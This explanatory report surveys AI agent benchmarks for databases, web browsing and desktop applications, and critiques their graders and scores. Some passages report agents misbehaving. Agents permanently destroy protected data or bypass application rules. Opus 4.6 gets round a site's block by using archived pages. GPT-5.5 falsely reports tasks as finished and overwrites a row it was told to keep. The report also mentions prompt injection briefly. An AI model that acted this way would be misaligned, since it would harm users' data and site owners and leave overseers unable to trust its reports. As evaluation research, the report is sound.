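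Agents can still pass some faulty questions, so the error rates don't mean that graders reject half of all correct answers. Between 24% and 30% of the faulty questions are ambiguous, and an agent may choose the same reading as the annotator. XLANG Lab also updated its reference queries in October 2025, after Jin and Zhu had taken their copy, so the current error rate may be lower. But some questions in that copy were nearly impossible to pass fairly. Seven required the agent to remove quotation marks from its answer but didn't include that instruction.

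To see how much this matters, Jin and Zhu took 100 random BIRD questions, corrected the 48 that had errors, and ran 16 openly available agents on the old and new versions. The ranking changed a great deal:

| Agent | Rank before corrections | Rank after corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual-SQL | 1 | 7 |
| OpenSearch-SQL | 2 | 11 |
| GSR | 4 | 13 |
| GenaSQL | 6 | 1 (tied) |
| CHESS | 7 | 1 (tied) |
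| MAC-SQL | 14 | 5 |

CHESS's accuracy rose from 62% to 81% after Jin and Zhu corrected the annotators' mistakes. On 12 of the questions newly marked correct, they had changed only the reference query, and CHESS's original answer had been right on 11 of those. SFT CodeS-15B's accuracy fell from 56% to 52%, partly because it had been marked correct on questions where it made the same mistakes as the annotators.

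With only 100 questions, a move of a place or two could be luck, but a gain of 19 points is much less likely to be. Correcting the sample also changed the overall order a lot. The ranking on the uncorrected sample had a correlation of 0.85 with the ranking on all of BIRD's development questions (1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship), but only 0.32 with the ranking on the corrected sample.

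This makes the top BIRD score hard to interpret. If the hidden test questions have errors at a similar rate, a system that scores 80% is probably reproducing some of the annotators' mistakes.

### Changing data instead of reading it

Agents are often better at changing data than at analyzing it. GPT-5 completed the first part of 58.4% of BIRD-Interact's data-management tasks and 15.6% of its business-analysis tasks. Huo and colleagues explain that data-management commands follow standard patterns, while analysis depends on each company's own definitions.

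A mistaken update can do more harm than a mistaken query, though, because it can overwrite the only copy of the data. The main protection is the transaction, a group of changes that the database can still cancel. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) tested agents on tasks such as adding 10% to every order from Turkish customers. Suppose a careful agent first counts the orders it expects to change and finds 900. It then opens a transaction and runs the update, but the database reports 50,000 changed rows because the agent forgot to limit the update to Turkey. The agent can still roll back the transaction, which restores the old values. If it had already committed the changes, it would need a backup to restore them.

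Database products differ in what they can undo. PostgreSQL can roll back the deletion of a whole table, whereas MySQL makes the deletion permanent immediately. Kaya and colleagues ran six small open models as agents on nine database systems with their default settings. The agents permanently lost protected data in none of 432 attempts on Cassandra, which saves a snapshot before it empties or deletes a table, and in 15% of attempts on SQLite. In more than half of the cases of loss, they had destroyed only a backup copy of the orders. The choice of model mattered about as much as the choice of database, with loss rates ranging from 3.0% to 16.8% across models.

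Stronger models would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but the results on recovery don't depend on the model, because Kaya and colleagues also ran a fixed list of mistakes by script on four systems. The backups that the vendors recommend restored the protected rows every time. Restricting the agent's permissions helped less, because an agent that needs to delete some rows for its work can also delete the wrong ones.

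Zhang points out another limit of rolling back a transaction, which is that it restores the database but not the files or outside services that the agent has also changed. For example, it can't recall emails the agent has already sent to customers about the new prices.

Agents can also break rules that nobody wrote into the database. A university might let each instructor advise at most ten students, and rely on its enrollment software to enforce the limit. An agent that writes directly to the database bypasses that software. *When the Application Layer Is Disposable* (2026) tested models in this situation with only the schema. Every response was a plain command that would have broken the intended rule.

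Even agents that know the rule can break it. Two agents could each count nine students at the same moment and each add a tenth, leaving the instructor with eleven. Some models tried to prevent this by locking tables so that nobody else could write to them, and one locked seven of the database's eight tables to insert a single row. Others used weaker locks that work only if every other program follows the same convention. A safer solution is to put the rule in the database, which can then reject any change that breaks it.

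Migrations, which move data to a new structure or a different product, require agents to both read and write data. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 63.9% on the company's internal migration tasks, compared with 57.8% for Claude Fable 5.1, 50.3% for Claude Fable 5 and 42.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has a substantial lead of 21 points over Sol, which was released three months earlier. But OpenAI's announcement doesn't describe the tasks, so a failure could be anything from a lost table to a minor formatting error.

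Moving code from one database product to another is risky because each has its own dialect of SQL. For instance, Oracle treats empty text as a missing value, but PostgreSQL doesn't, so a query that finds customers without a phone number can run in both and return different customers. *Does a Self-Learning Migration Agent Learn?* (2026) tested agents on moving code from Oracle to PostgreSQL, and found that a program that copied the most similar known example beat every system based on a language model. The result may reflect the test more than the models' ability, because migration code is repetitive and that favors copying. Copying is still worth trying first because it is so simple.

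### Why company databases are harder

A company's own vocabulary is often the first obstacle. Snowflake, which sells cloud databases, gives the example of a manager who asks for the "top-performing" products. The manager could mean revenue, profit margin, units sold or customer ratings, and each produces a valid query with a different answer. Column names can be just as unclear. A column called "trn_val_01" might hold transaction values, but an agent can't be sure from the name.

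Early BIRD results roughly show how much definitions help. In March 2023, ChatGPT scored 39.3% with the benchmark's hints and 26.8% without them. In May 2024, an IBM system scored 67.9% with hints and 57.1% without, so hints still helped a stronger system.

Documentation can also be wrong. The notes for BIRD's database of California schools described one column as not useful, and the annotators ignored that column. Jin and Zhu looked at the data and found that it separates schools from school districts. Every reference query that left it out risked counting districts as schools.

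Tests on company data suggest that public benchmarks understate how hard the job is. According to *GROUND*, models with excellent scores on public benchmarks did poorly on *BEAVER*, a benchmark built from real private data warehouses. *ESQ-Bench* (2026) found a similar drop on business-style Oracle databases, where GPT-4o scored 79.8% on the easiest level and 57.2% on a harder one. The best predictors of failure were the number of tables a query had to join and the share of old, cryptic names. Models newer than GPT-4o should cope better with queries that join many tables, but they still can't work out a private definition that appears nowhere in the data.

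The obvious remedy is to write the definitions down, and *ESQ-Bench* recommends starting with comments on the most confusing columns. *Schema-Free Text-to-SQL* (2026) instead recovers the definitions from the log of past queries, which shows, for example, whether analysts always connect two tables through the same column or always leave out canceled orders when they calculate revenue. This can save a company months of documentation, but the agent will also learn the analysts' mistakes, such as counting instalments twice.

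## How well do agents find information and complete tasks on the web?

A company can document its own database for an agent, but on the web the agent has to use sites that other people built for human visitors and can change at any time. Agents use these sites to find information, such as which airlines fly from Boston to Lisbon in May, and to complete tasks, such as booking a seat. If a search agent opens a useless page, it can try another. An agent making a booking has to fill in a particular airline's form, and a wrong date may cost the user money.

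The best agents now do well on short tests of finding information and completing tasks on the web. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra answers 91.5% of the questions on a hard search benchmark, and several agents complete over 90% of short tasks on live websites. Scores are much lower when the answer depends on recent facts or the task involves several sites.

### Three views of the same page

Suppose an agent is buying shoes. Its harness can show it the shop's page in three ways, and each leaves something out.

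The first is the page's HTML, the code that tells the browser what to display. It often includes details that aren't visible on the screen, but most of the code is useless to the agent, and it can be very long. According to *Signal-Driven Observation for Long-Horizon Web Agents* (2026), a single page of the business software ServiceNow can take up 40,000 to 500,000 tokens.

The second is the accessibility tree, an outline of the page's text and controls. Browsers produce it for screen readers, which read pages aloud to blind users. On the shoe page it might list a heading, a price and a button called "Add to cart". The tree is much shorter than the HTML, but it leaves out the layout and depends on the site's designers to label things properly. If they didn't label the color swatches, the agent sees four buttons with no names.

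The third is a screenshot, which shows that the swatches are red, blue, green and black. However, it covers only the part of the page in the window, and it doesn't show the sizes inside a closed menu or where a link leads. The agent also has to work out exactly where to click.

A harness can combine all three. BrowserGym, which several benchmarks use, supplies them at every step. A single observation often exceeds 20,000 tokens, and at that rate fifty steps would fill a million-token context window.

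Strong agents can now do most ordinary tasks from screenshots alone, but a page's source code is still a useful fallback. In *Odysseys*, a test of long web tasks (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026), a product page failed to display properly, so GPT-5.4 searched its source code and found the sizes and stock levels there. It used this method in 23 attempts.

### Questions that are hard to answer but easy to check

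BrowseComp, the best-known search benchmark, was released by OpenAI in April 2025 and has 1,266 questions with short answers. The question writers worked backward, choosing a person, place or thing and then listing facts that together fit nothing else (Allabadi, Bradbury and Malof, 2025, *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents*). One question asks for a short-lived television series from the 1990s. One of its actors was born in Tennessee, another had immigrated from the Caribbean, and a third had a father who spent over thirty years in law enforcement. Finding the series could mean looking through the casts of hundreds of shows, but anyone who has the title can check it by reading a few biographies.

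*LakeQA* (2026) reports that the writers also tested the questions' difficulty. They tried up to five simple searches to make sure that none revealed the answer, and confirmed that the leading models of the time failed. If another person could find the answer within ten minutes, the writer added more conditions.

Checking an answer is also easier for agents than finding one. In *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025), the model GLM-4.5 made about 75 tool calls to find a possible answer and 18 to check one.

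When BrowseComp came out, most systems scored below 10%, and the best scored about 50% using a lot of computing power. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* gives 65.8% for GPT-5.2 and 82.7% for GPT-5.4, which came out in March 2026. By September, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 90.4%, Claude Opus 5 90.8% and Astra 91.5%. OpenAI cautions that its search system and the internet also changed between its tests of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, so the models don't account for all the improvement.

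Several agents working together can do slightly better than one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 describes teams of agents that search at the same time and message each other. A team of ten scored 93.6%, about 3 points more than the best single agent, and was 5.9 times as fast as a single agent with a large token budget. A team of five was 5.6 times as fast, so doubling the team saved little time and added to the cost.

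### How much of this is really searching?

An agent can also get a BrowseComp question right because it already knows the answer or finds it in a leaked copy of the test. *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026) warns that the questions and answers increasingly appear in papers, leaderboards and logs. OpenAI and Anthropic block websites known to contain them, but blocking can't remove anything a model learned in training.

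*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested how much models rely on what they already know. Without web access, MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of BrowseComp questions correctly in at least one of four attempts. When agents could search, more than half of their queries were based on their own guesses rather than anything they had found.

Guessing an answer and then checking it is reasonable, but the agents handled the search results badly. LiveBrowseComp tested six models with a fixed collection of documents to search, after removing every document that supported the right answer. The models answered 6.2% of the questions on average, compared with 26.1% when they couldn't search at all. Some of this drop could be sensible caution about unsupported hunches, but caution doesn't explain why the agents used the right evidence less than a third of the time when their searches did find it.

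The team then wrote 335 new questions, each of which depends on an obscure fact published in the previous 90 days, such as a newly reported software flaw. Without the web, every model scored below 2%. With it, they did much worse than on BrowseComp:

| Model | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 43.2% |
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3% | 41.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.3% | 41.4% |
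| DeepSeek v3.2 | 51.4% | 37.6% |
| GLM 5.1 | 68.0% | 33.9% |

People did about as well on the new questions as on BrowseComp, solving 31% and 30% of the ones they tried. They spent at least two hours on a question before giving up. GPT-5.4 beat the human searchers on both tests, but its lead shrank from about 42 percentage points on BrowseComp to 12 on the new questions. DeepSeek v3.2, the weakest of the five models on BrowseComp, overtook GLM 5.1 on the new questions.

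GPT-5.4's BrowseComp score here is about 10 points lower than the one OpenAI reported, likely in part because the team used a plain harness that doesn't condense earlier work when the context window fills up. Astra and Opus 5 came out after this test and may do better on recent facts, but a BrowseComp score above 90% doesn't show that they do. BrowseComp also grades only a short final answer, so it doesn't measure whether an agent can complete tasks on a website.

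### Acting on copies of websites

WebArena, released in 2023, tests how well agents find information and complete tasks on working copies of websites, including a shop and a forum, which researchers run on their own computers. An agent can place an order or delete a post without affecting anyone, and every agent starts from the same pages. Depending on the task, the grader checks the agent's answer, the address of the page it reached or what it changed on the site. In 2023 the best agent, which used GPT-4, completed about 14% of the tasks, and people completed about 78%.

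The most recent results are for WebArena-Verified, a revised version of WebArena with more reliable tasks and graders (the original graders sometimes rejected correct work). GPT-5.4 scored 67.3% in March 2026 using both the page structure and screenshots, only 2 points more than GPT-5.2. OpenAI left WebArena out of the computer-use results it published for Astra in September, so it's unclear how much the newest models have improved.

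### Testing agents on live websites

Tests on copies of websites are safe and repeatable, but researchers can build only a few copies. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) credits Mind2Web, from 2023, as the first dataset for agents meant to work across many websites. The dataset used pages saved from real sites, but only those on the route a person had recorded, so an agent could not take another route that would have worked on the real site.

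WebVoyager, another benchmark, tests agents on 15 live websites. By early 2025, developers had reported success rates close to 90% for two agents, OpenAI's Operator and the open-source Browser Use. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, suspected that the test was too easy. They built a simple agent that could only search Google and open a result, and it solved 51% of a sample of WebVoyager tasks. They also found that the benchmark's model judge often marked failed tasks as successes when the agent claimed to have completed them.

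They therefore created Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on 136 live websites. One task is to find full-time legal jobs in San Diego County that pay at least $4,000 a month. Each agent started on the right website, with instructions not to use Google, and at least two people judged each attempt. Operator succeeded in 61.3% of tasks and Claude 3.7 in 56.3%. The other four agents scored between 28.0% and 30.7%. Browser Use, at 30.0%, was about 60 points below its reported WebVoyager score. The gap is partly due to exaggeration in the earlier score, but the new tasks are also harder. The simple search agent solved only 22% of a sample of them.

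Operator's most common mistake was using a site's filters or sorting options incorrectly, for example by setting the wrong price range. This accounted for 57.7% of its failures. Even when it succeeded, it took 2.6 times as many steps as a person, and hard tasks could take up to 44 minutes.

Scores have risen a great deal since then. Steel.dev's *Online-Mind2Web*, a ranking kept by a company that sells browser software for agents, lists results up to April 2026:

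| Agent | Score | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Browser Use Cloud | 97.0% | Its developer, using its own model judge |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.8% | OpenAI, without public records of the attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Agent Browser Protocol | 90.5% | The harness's developer, with all results public |
| Navigator | 78.7% | Human judges, reported by its developer |
| ChatGPT Atlas, agent mode | 70.9% | OpenAI, without public records of the attempts |
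| Operator | 61.3% | Human judges, reported by Xue and colleagues |

The choice of judge can change a score by more than 10 points. Navigator scored 78.7% with human judges but 64.7% with the automatic judge that Xue and colleagues developed. Claude 4.5 scored lower with human judges (55.0%) than with the automatic one (59.3%). A lead of a few points therefore means little, but a rise from 61% to over 90% is too large to come from the choice of judge alone. Scores on WebVoyager are even closer to the maximum, and Steel.dev's *Browser Agent Leaderboards* lists an agent using Claude Fable 5 at 99.19%.

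Independent results for the browser agents that consumers use are scarce and old. One is Xue and colleagues' test of Operator. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), from Princeton University, also tested 22 combinations of model, settings and harness, but these were research setups rather than finished products. GPT-5 in the SeeAct harness scored highest on Online-Mind2Web, at 42.3%, and the whole run cost $171, or 57 cents per task. Claude Sonnet 4 in Browser Use scored 40.0% and cost $1,577, over nine times as much. The *HAL* website, which publishes these results, has stopped adding new models, so it can't be used to check the scores above 90%.

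### Errands that involve several sites

Many everyday errands involve more than one website. Jang and colleagues built *Odysseys* to test agents on such errands. They based many of its 200 tasks on the browsing histories of volunteers in the US and UK. One easy task is to find a recipe for roasted Brussels sprouts, check whether a certain pot comes in light green, and find a video about a dishwasher part. One hard task is to plan a trip to all 30 major-league baseball stadiums, with a game at each, transport between them, places to stay and local food.

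The agents worked on the live web and could take up to 100 steps. Each task has about six checkpoints on average, and a model judge examined the screenshots for each one. These are the strict scores from April 2026:

| Model | All tasks | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.5% | 97.8% | 71.7% | 11.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 33.5% | 80.0% | 58.7% | 3.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31.0% | 82.2% | 50.0% | 1.8% |
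| GPT-5.4 mini | 10.5% | 22.2% | 19.6% | 1.8% |

GPT-5.4 completed 92.8% of the tasks on Online-Mind2Web but only a third of these. Longer tasks give an agent more chances to make a mistake, but that explains only part of the drop. If GPT-5.4 had met each of six checkpoints 92.8% of the time, and its mistakes had been independent, it would have completed 0.928⁶, or about 64%, of the tasks. Its partial score was 55.4%, so it missed almost half of the checkpoints.

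The two best models tended to fail in different ways. In 6 of the 12 attempts where Opus 4.6 met no checkpoints, it kept researching and never wrote the document the user wanted. GPT-5.4 met no checkpoints in seven attempts, and in four of these it wrote a long, sensible plan and then stopped after a few steps, sometimes without using the browser. Both models scored zero on tasks where they got stuck on the first stage, such as collecting the game schedules for the stadium trip.

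Opus 4.6 also reached the step limit on 39% of tasks, and it completed many more tasks when Jang and colleagues allowed 200 steps. But 100 steps took it about 30 minutes and cost $2.50, and Jang and colleagues doubt that users would wait that long. GPT-5.4 needed fewer model calls because it sent about two actions at a time, such as typing a search and pressing Enter, whereas Opus 4.6 waited for a new screenshot after every action.

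OpenAI reports that Astra, with an updated Codex harness, completes Mind2Web tasks 1.9 times as fast as GPT-5.6 Sol did with the previous version of the harness. Some of that gain comes from the harness, and OpenAI doesn't give the times in minutes.

### What stops agents on live sites

Tests on live websites tend to leave out the sites that are hardest for agents to use. Jang and colleagues removed tasks that required a login, which excludes errands such as paying a bill from a bank account or reordering last week's groceries. Xue and colleagues removed sites protected by CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep bots out. An agent can ask its user to log in or solve the puzzle, but then the user has to stay available.

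Sites can also block an agent without showing it a puzzle. When a site refused to show Opus 4.6 a page, the agent sometimes found an old copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of the web. It recovered a class schedule this way. This workaround is resourceful, but an archived schedule may be out of date, and the site's owner may have blocked agents on purpose. Jang and colleagues list the workaround among the behaviors that developers may need to restrict.

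Even an open site may soon change. Xue and colleagues checked 650 tasks from the original Mind2Web about two years after its release and found that 47% no longer worked or had outdated solutions. Sites had changed their structure or removed features. An agent that reads the current page can adapt to a button that has moved, but one that follows a recorded route may fail. Unexpected pop-up windows were also one of the main reasons that several agents took almost twice as many steps on failed tasks as on successful ones. Some pages contain text planted to mislead agents, an attack called prompt injection.

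The tasks in *Odysseys* avoid purchases and submitted forms because these would have real consequences. A perfect score therefore doesn't show that an agent can do either, though most errands that matter end in one or the other. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.4 quotes a customer that tested it on about 30,000 websites for property taxes and homeowners' associations. The model succeeded on the first attempt 95% of the time and always within three attempts, while earlier models managed about 73% to 79%. This is a customer's testimonial, and the work is more repetitive than most people's errands, but it suggests that agents can be dependable on a narrow set of sites.

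*Towards an Agent-First Web* argues that websites should change to accommodate agents, which now have to use pages designed for people. For example, a shop could let an agent request a size and color directly, so that it wouldn't have to deal with unlabeled swatches and closed menus. Agents have improved greatly without such changes, so they may not need the changes to read a page or fill in a form. But they do need a site owner's cooperation to get past logins or bot defenses, and owners who earn money by showing ads to people have little reason to cooperate.

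## Can agents carry a long job across desktop applications?

An agent on a desktop can open any program its user can, whereas an agent on a website depends on the site's owner. The desktop agent can also carry work between programs, for example by reading a price in an email, checking it against a bank statement and entering it in a form.

Agents now do short desktop tasks well but are much less successful at long ones. On OSWorld, the best-known test of short tasks, the leading models score more than 10 points above the human baseline. Tasks in OSWorld 2.0 typically take a person about 1.6 hours, and the highest strict score published by late November 2026 was 41.7%. The developer had modified the tasks and grading for that run.

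### How an agent uses a screen

Suppose a user asks for double line spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document. The harness takes a screenshot and passes it to the model, which first locates the paragraphs on the screen so it can select them. Its tool call gives the position as coordinates, such as 410 pixels from the left and 300 from the top, and the harness drags the mouse from there. Then the harness takes another screenshot. If the text is highlighted, the model can move on to the spacing menu. If it isn't, the drag missed and the model has to try again.

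Some agents divide this work between models. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) studies one called Agent S2. A large model plans each step and judges from the next screenshot whether it worked, while a smaller model finds the coordinates. Other agents use a single model for everything.

Agents used to have major trouble finding the right control on a screen, but they are improving. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of locating controls in professional software. GPT-5.6 Sol, released three months earlier, scores 76.9%.

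Timing problems are harder to fix. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, a pop-up offer drifts across a hotel-booking page. The agent can see the close button, but the button has moved by the time the agent clicks.

Giving the agent the accessibility tree as well as the screenshot has mixed effects. Abhyankar and colleagues tested this on one task per program. The number of steps fell from 49 to 17 for an image-editing task, but rose from 14 to 50, the maximum allowed, for a spreadsheet task. Producing the tree also took 3 to 26 seconds.

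Many desktop agents can also write code, which is faster when the work is repetitive or the data is already in a file. According to *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-5.5 worked mainly through code and direct changes to files in 77 of 108 attempts, compared with 15 for Claude Opus 4.7. Opus more often combined code with the mouse and keyboard.

Agents can make up for slow reactions by writing code. GPT-5.5 reached a passing score in Chrome's dinosaur game, where the player has to jump over obstacles, by writing a script that read the pixels and pressed the keys. But using code can also lead to mistakes. When another task required an animated slide made of objects that the user could edit, GPT-5.5 generated a series of pictures instead. In a third task, it edited a spreadsheet's underlying code and overwrote a row that it had to leave unchanged.

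### Why beating the human baseline wasn't enough

XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* appeared in April 2024 with 369 tasks in ordinary programs, including a web browser, an email program and an office suite. Each task starts from a prepared state, such as an open document, and a script checks the result. People completed 72.36% of the tasks, while the best model completed 12.24%. The models mainly had trouble locating controls and knowing how to use the programs.

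Many of the tasks and graders had faults. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes about 300 repairs. Some websites had changed or begun to block bots, and some graders rejected valid solutions. In the line-spacing task, for instance, an agent could reasonably either double the empty line between the two paragraphs or leave it alone. The team mostly repaired the graders and left the tasks unchanged. In July 2025, the best agent scored 60.76% on the repaired version.

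A year later, the leading models had passed the human score. That June, the trade publication R&D World (2026) listed scores of 83.4% to 85.4% for Anthropic's models and 78.7% for GPT-5.5.

This comparison is less impressive than it looks. The human score comes from the original tasks, and people might also do better now that the graders accept more valid solutions. More importantly, the tasks are small. The median one takes a person about two minutes, and most involve a single program. A worker who can change line spacing and rename a file may still be unable to prepare a budget, because that also requires finding the right figures, noticing when two conflict and remembering what the manager asked for. The difference between small tasks and whole jobs can be large. Claude Opus 4.8 scored over 83% on OSWorld-Verified and 20.6% on OSWorld 2.0.

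### What OSWorld 2.0 adds

OSWorld 2.0 has 108 tasks, such as applying for a visa, editing a video, rebuilding a machine part from a drawing and preparing purchase orders. The median task takes a person about 48 times as long as one in the original OSWorld. A small group of trained annotators created about 90% of the tasks, using real documents where possible. Two people worked through each task to confirm it could be done.

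The team also built or hosted 31 websites for the tasks, including an email service, a bank and a team chat. This avoids the changing pages and blocked visits that caused problems in the first version.

In ten of the tasks, new information arrives while the agent is working. One is a purchase-order task in which a manager posts budget rules in the team chat. Later messages make an exception for one item, then raise the hardware budget and change the approved supplier. An agent that reads the chat only at the start will fill in the form incorrectly, even if all its clicks are accurate.

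Six tasks require the agent to ask the user something. Another AI model plays the user and answers from a fixed set of facts. In one of these tasks, a visa application, the program costs $18,000 but the applicant's financial certificate shows only $12,000. Opus 4.7 noticed the shortfall, asked for a new certificate and checked it before submitting the application. Weaker agents submitted it without proof of sufficient funds.

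### Filing an expense claim in 493 steps

One task asks the agent to claim expenses for a trip to a conference and a talk at Stanford University. The receipts are in the user's email, the charges are in a bank account, and the instructions for filling in the claim are in a policy document. The user also mentions that an earlier claim contains their personal details. Partway through the task, a new email can change what the agent has to claim, and the agent has to ask the user about one inconsistency.

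*OSWorld 2.0* describes an attempt that took 493 steps across five applications. By step 9 the agent had found the policy's account codes, which differ for flights and living costs. It then went through the email, where it had to pick out the total of $2,353.99 from a receipt for four nights in Menlo Park. The receipt also listed $1,846.00 for the room, $260.61 in service fees and $247.38 in taxes.

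At step 139 the agent opened the earlier claim to find the user's employee number and cost center, which appeared nowhere else. At step 249 it checked the flights and lodging against the bank records. The policy also required supporting documents, so at step 274 it wrote a short program that assembled its screenshots of the receipts into three files. It then started the claim form, about 280 steps after reading the account codes it needed.

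The agent submitted the claim at step 492 and earned a partial score of 76%. It had entered the wrong location for some daily allowances and left a few images out of the attachments, so its strict score was zero. Most of the work was useful, but an accounts department might well send the claim back.

### Completed jobs, step limits and costs

These are the main results from June 2026, with a limit of 500 steps per task. The first three agents could send several actions at once, while the others had to wait for a new screenshot after each action.

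| Model | Strict score | Partial score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | $34 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | $26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% | $22 |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 22.3% | $2 |

GPT-5.5 met about as many checkpoints as Opus 4.7 but fully completed fewer tasks. The cost per fully completed task, calculated by dividing the cost per task by the strict score, was about $350 for Opus 4.8, $195 for GPT-5.5 and $185 for Opus 4.7. Opus 4.8 came first, but it cost twice as much as Opus 4.7 and completed only two or three more tasks.

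A higher step limit didn't help GPT-5.5, whose strict score stayed at about 13% to 14% with 150, 300 or 500 steps. An analysis of the trajectories suggests this is because GPT-5.5 usually stopped too early or wrongly reported that it had finished. It did so in 90 of 108 attempts, and ran short of steps or time in only one. Opus 4.7 ran short in 26 attempts, so a higher limit might help it more.

Extra reasoning doesn't always help agents complete more jobs. Steel.dev lists two runs of Sonnet 4.6 with different reasoning settings. The maximum setting raised the partial score from 33.9% to 41.5% but lowered the strict score from 9.3% to 8.3%, or by about one task. It also raised the cost of the run from $1,550 to about $2,410.

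Longer jobs were much harder to complete. GPT-5.5 completed 24% of the jobs that take a person less than 45 minutes and about 5% of those that take 137 to 163 minutes. *OSWorld 2.0* gives results for four models on the 17 longest jobs, and no model completed any of these jobs.

Short jobs can also be hard for agents. Among jobs that take a person less than half an hour, 44% were hard, meaning that agents' average partial score was below 30%. Some of these jobs depend on reacting quickly or judging an image or a video, which people do with little effort.

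### What goes wrong along the way

Most of the failures were careless mistakes, such as forgetting an instruction or not checking the finished work. The agents rarely failed because they couldn't click a button or write code.

Agents often lost details they had already read. In the expense claim, an agent had to retain the account codes for hundreds of steps, and one that keeps them only in its running notes or a shortened history can lose them. Similarly, an agent trying to rebuild a metal bracket from an engineering drawing read the dimensions and produced a plausible part, but failed to match every dimension to the right feature. Its partial score was 35% after 202 steps.

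Agents also missed updates. In the purchase-order task, Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet in order but overlooked an approval that arrived late. The team lists changing instructions among the agents' main weaknesses, but the scores only weakly support this. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 each completed three of the ten tasks with changing information, a higher rate than either achieved on the full benchmark. Ten tasks are too few to show whether updates are unusually difficult.

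When information was missing, weaker agents tended to guess or carry on without it, as they did with the visa application. Opus 4.7 was better at asking the user. On the six tasks that require asking, its partial score was 52.0%, compared with 43.1% for GPT-5.5, but each completed only one task.

The most common problem was a nearly right result, which occurred in more than 80% of the attempts by each of the four models in the trajectory analysis. In one task, the agent had to black out every spider in a video game clip. Opus 4.7 produced a video with the right number of frames, but it missed a spider and blacked out some of the background. Watching the finished video carefully would have revealed both mistakes.

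The agents spent less than 7% of their activity on recovering from and repairing errors, even though they left errors in most of their finished work. More checking looks promising, since the agents often had most of the job right when they stopped.

GPT-5.5 first classified the agents' behavior, including its own, and people then checked its labels. The exact percentages therefore depend partly on judgment. The strict scores, which don't, also show that the agents left most jobs unfinished or wrong.

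### Scores since June

Scores have risen quickly, but developers have tested their models in different ways. The team issued a new release of the benchmark in August with changes to the tasks and grading. These are some of the later results on Steel.dev's list as of late November:

| Agent | Partial score | Strict score | Tester and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading |
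| Simular Sai | 73.0% | 28.3% | Simular, its developer |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | Not listed | OpenAI, on tasks that work offline |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 70.5% | Not listed | OpenAI, on tasks that work offline |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 69.2% | Not listed | Google, best of three runs on tasks that work offline |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 31.4% | Snorkel AI |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 66.9% | 32.0% | Meta, in its own harness |
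| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.7% | 27.3% | Snorkel AI |

The scores in the table mostly can't be used to rank the models. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 for its September system card on tasks that it had modified, and OpenAI tested Astra on a subset of tasks that need no internet access. The benchmark's team warns that even results from its official releases are comparable only within the same release.

Anthropic first reported a partial score of 70.6% for Opus 5. In Anthropic's later comparison with Fable 5.1, which the website Tabbit reproduces, Opus 5 scored 75.4%. Fable 5's score also rose, from 66.1% to 72.9%. Anthropic's changes to the tasks and grading are the most likely reason for these gains of about 5 and 7 points.

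Fable 5.1 beat Opus 5 by 2.5 points in Anthropic's comparison, and Astra beat it by 2.4 points in OpenAI's. This suggests that the two leaders are about equally good at these jobs, even though their published scores are more than 5 points apart. The estimate is crude, because a model that gains from one set of test conditions may not gain from another.

The fairest direct comparison in the table is between the two models Snorkel AI tested, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Opus 5 was ahead by about 6 points on the partial score and 4 points on the strict score. Snorkel AI helped create the benchmark but didn't develop either model.

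An agent's rank also depends on the score used. Steel.dev ranks agents by partial score because that score separates them more clearly, while Epoch AI charts the strict score. Sai is second in this table by partial score, but Muse Spark and Opus 5 completed more whole jobs. Sai's advantage is its price of $15.70 per task, or about $56 per completed job. That is less than a third of what Opus 4.7 cost in June, although the two may not have been tested on identical tasks.

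Even the best agent completed fewer than half of the jobs under strict scoring. The newest models may do better. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports improvements in reasoning and vision, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promises better computer use, but Steel.dev had no OSWorld 2.0 score for either company's new models by late November.

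### From slower than a person to faster

Early desktop agents were slow. In 2025, Abhyankar and colleagues reported that an agent took 12 minutes to double the line spacing of two paragraphs, a task that takes a typical user less than 30 seconds.

On 37 OSWorld tasks, Agent S2 spent 75% to 94% of its time planning each step and judging the result, depending on the program. The mouse and keyboard actions took almost no time. Because the prompt grew as the task went on, a late step could take three times as long as an early one.

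Agents also took unnecessary steps. Two graduate students worked out an efficient human route through each of the 369 tasks, and Abhyankar and colleagues used these routes to calculate an efficiency score:

efficiency score = average over all tasks of (steps needed / steps taken), with failed tasks counting as 0

An agent that takes 20 steps to complete a 10-step task gets half credit in the efficiency score. Agent S2 with Gemini 2.5 completed 41.4% of the tasks, but its efficiency score was 28.2%.

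A person can click a spreadsheet cell, type a formula and fill the column after looking at the screen once. When the human route could group such actions together, the score fell to 17.4%. The spreadsheet tasks required 13.6 actions on average, but only 5.9 groups.

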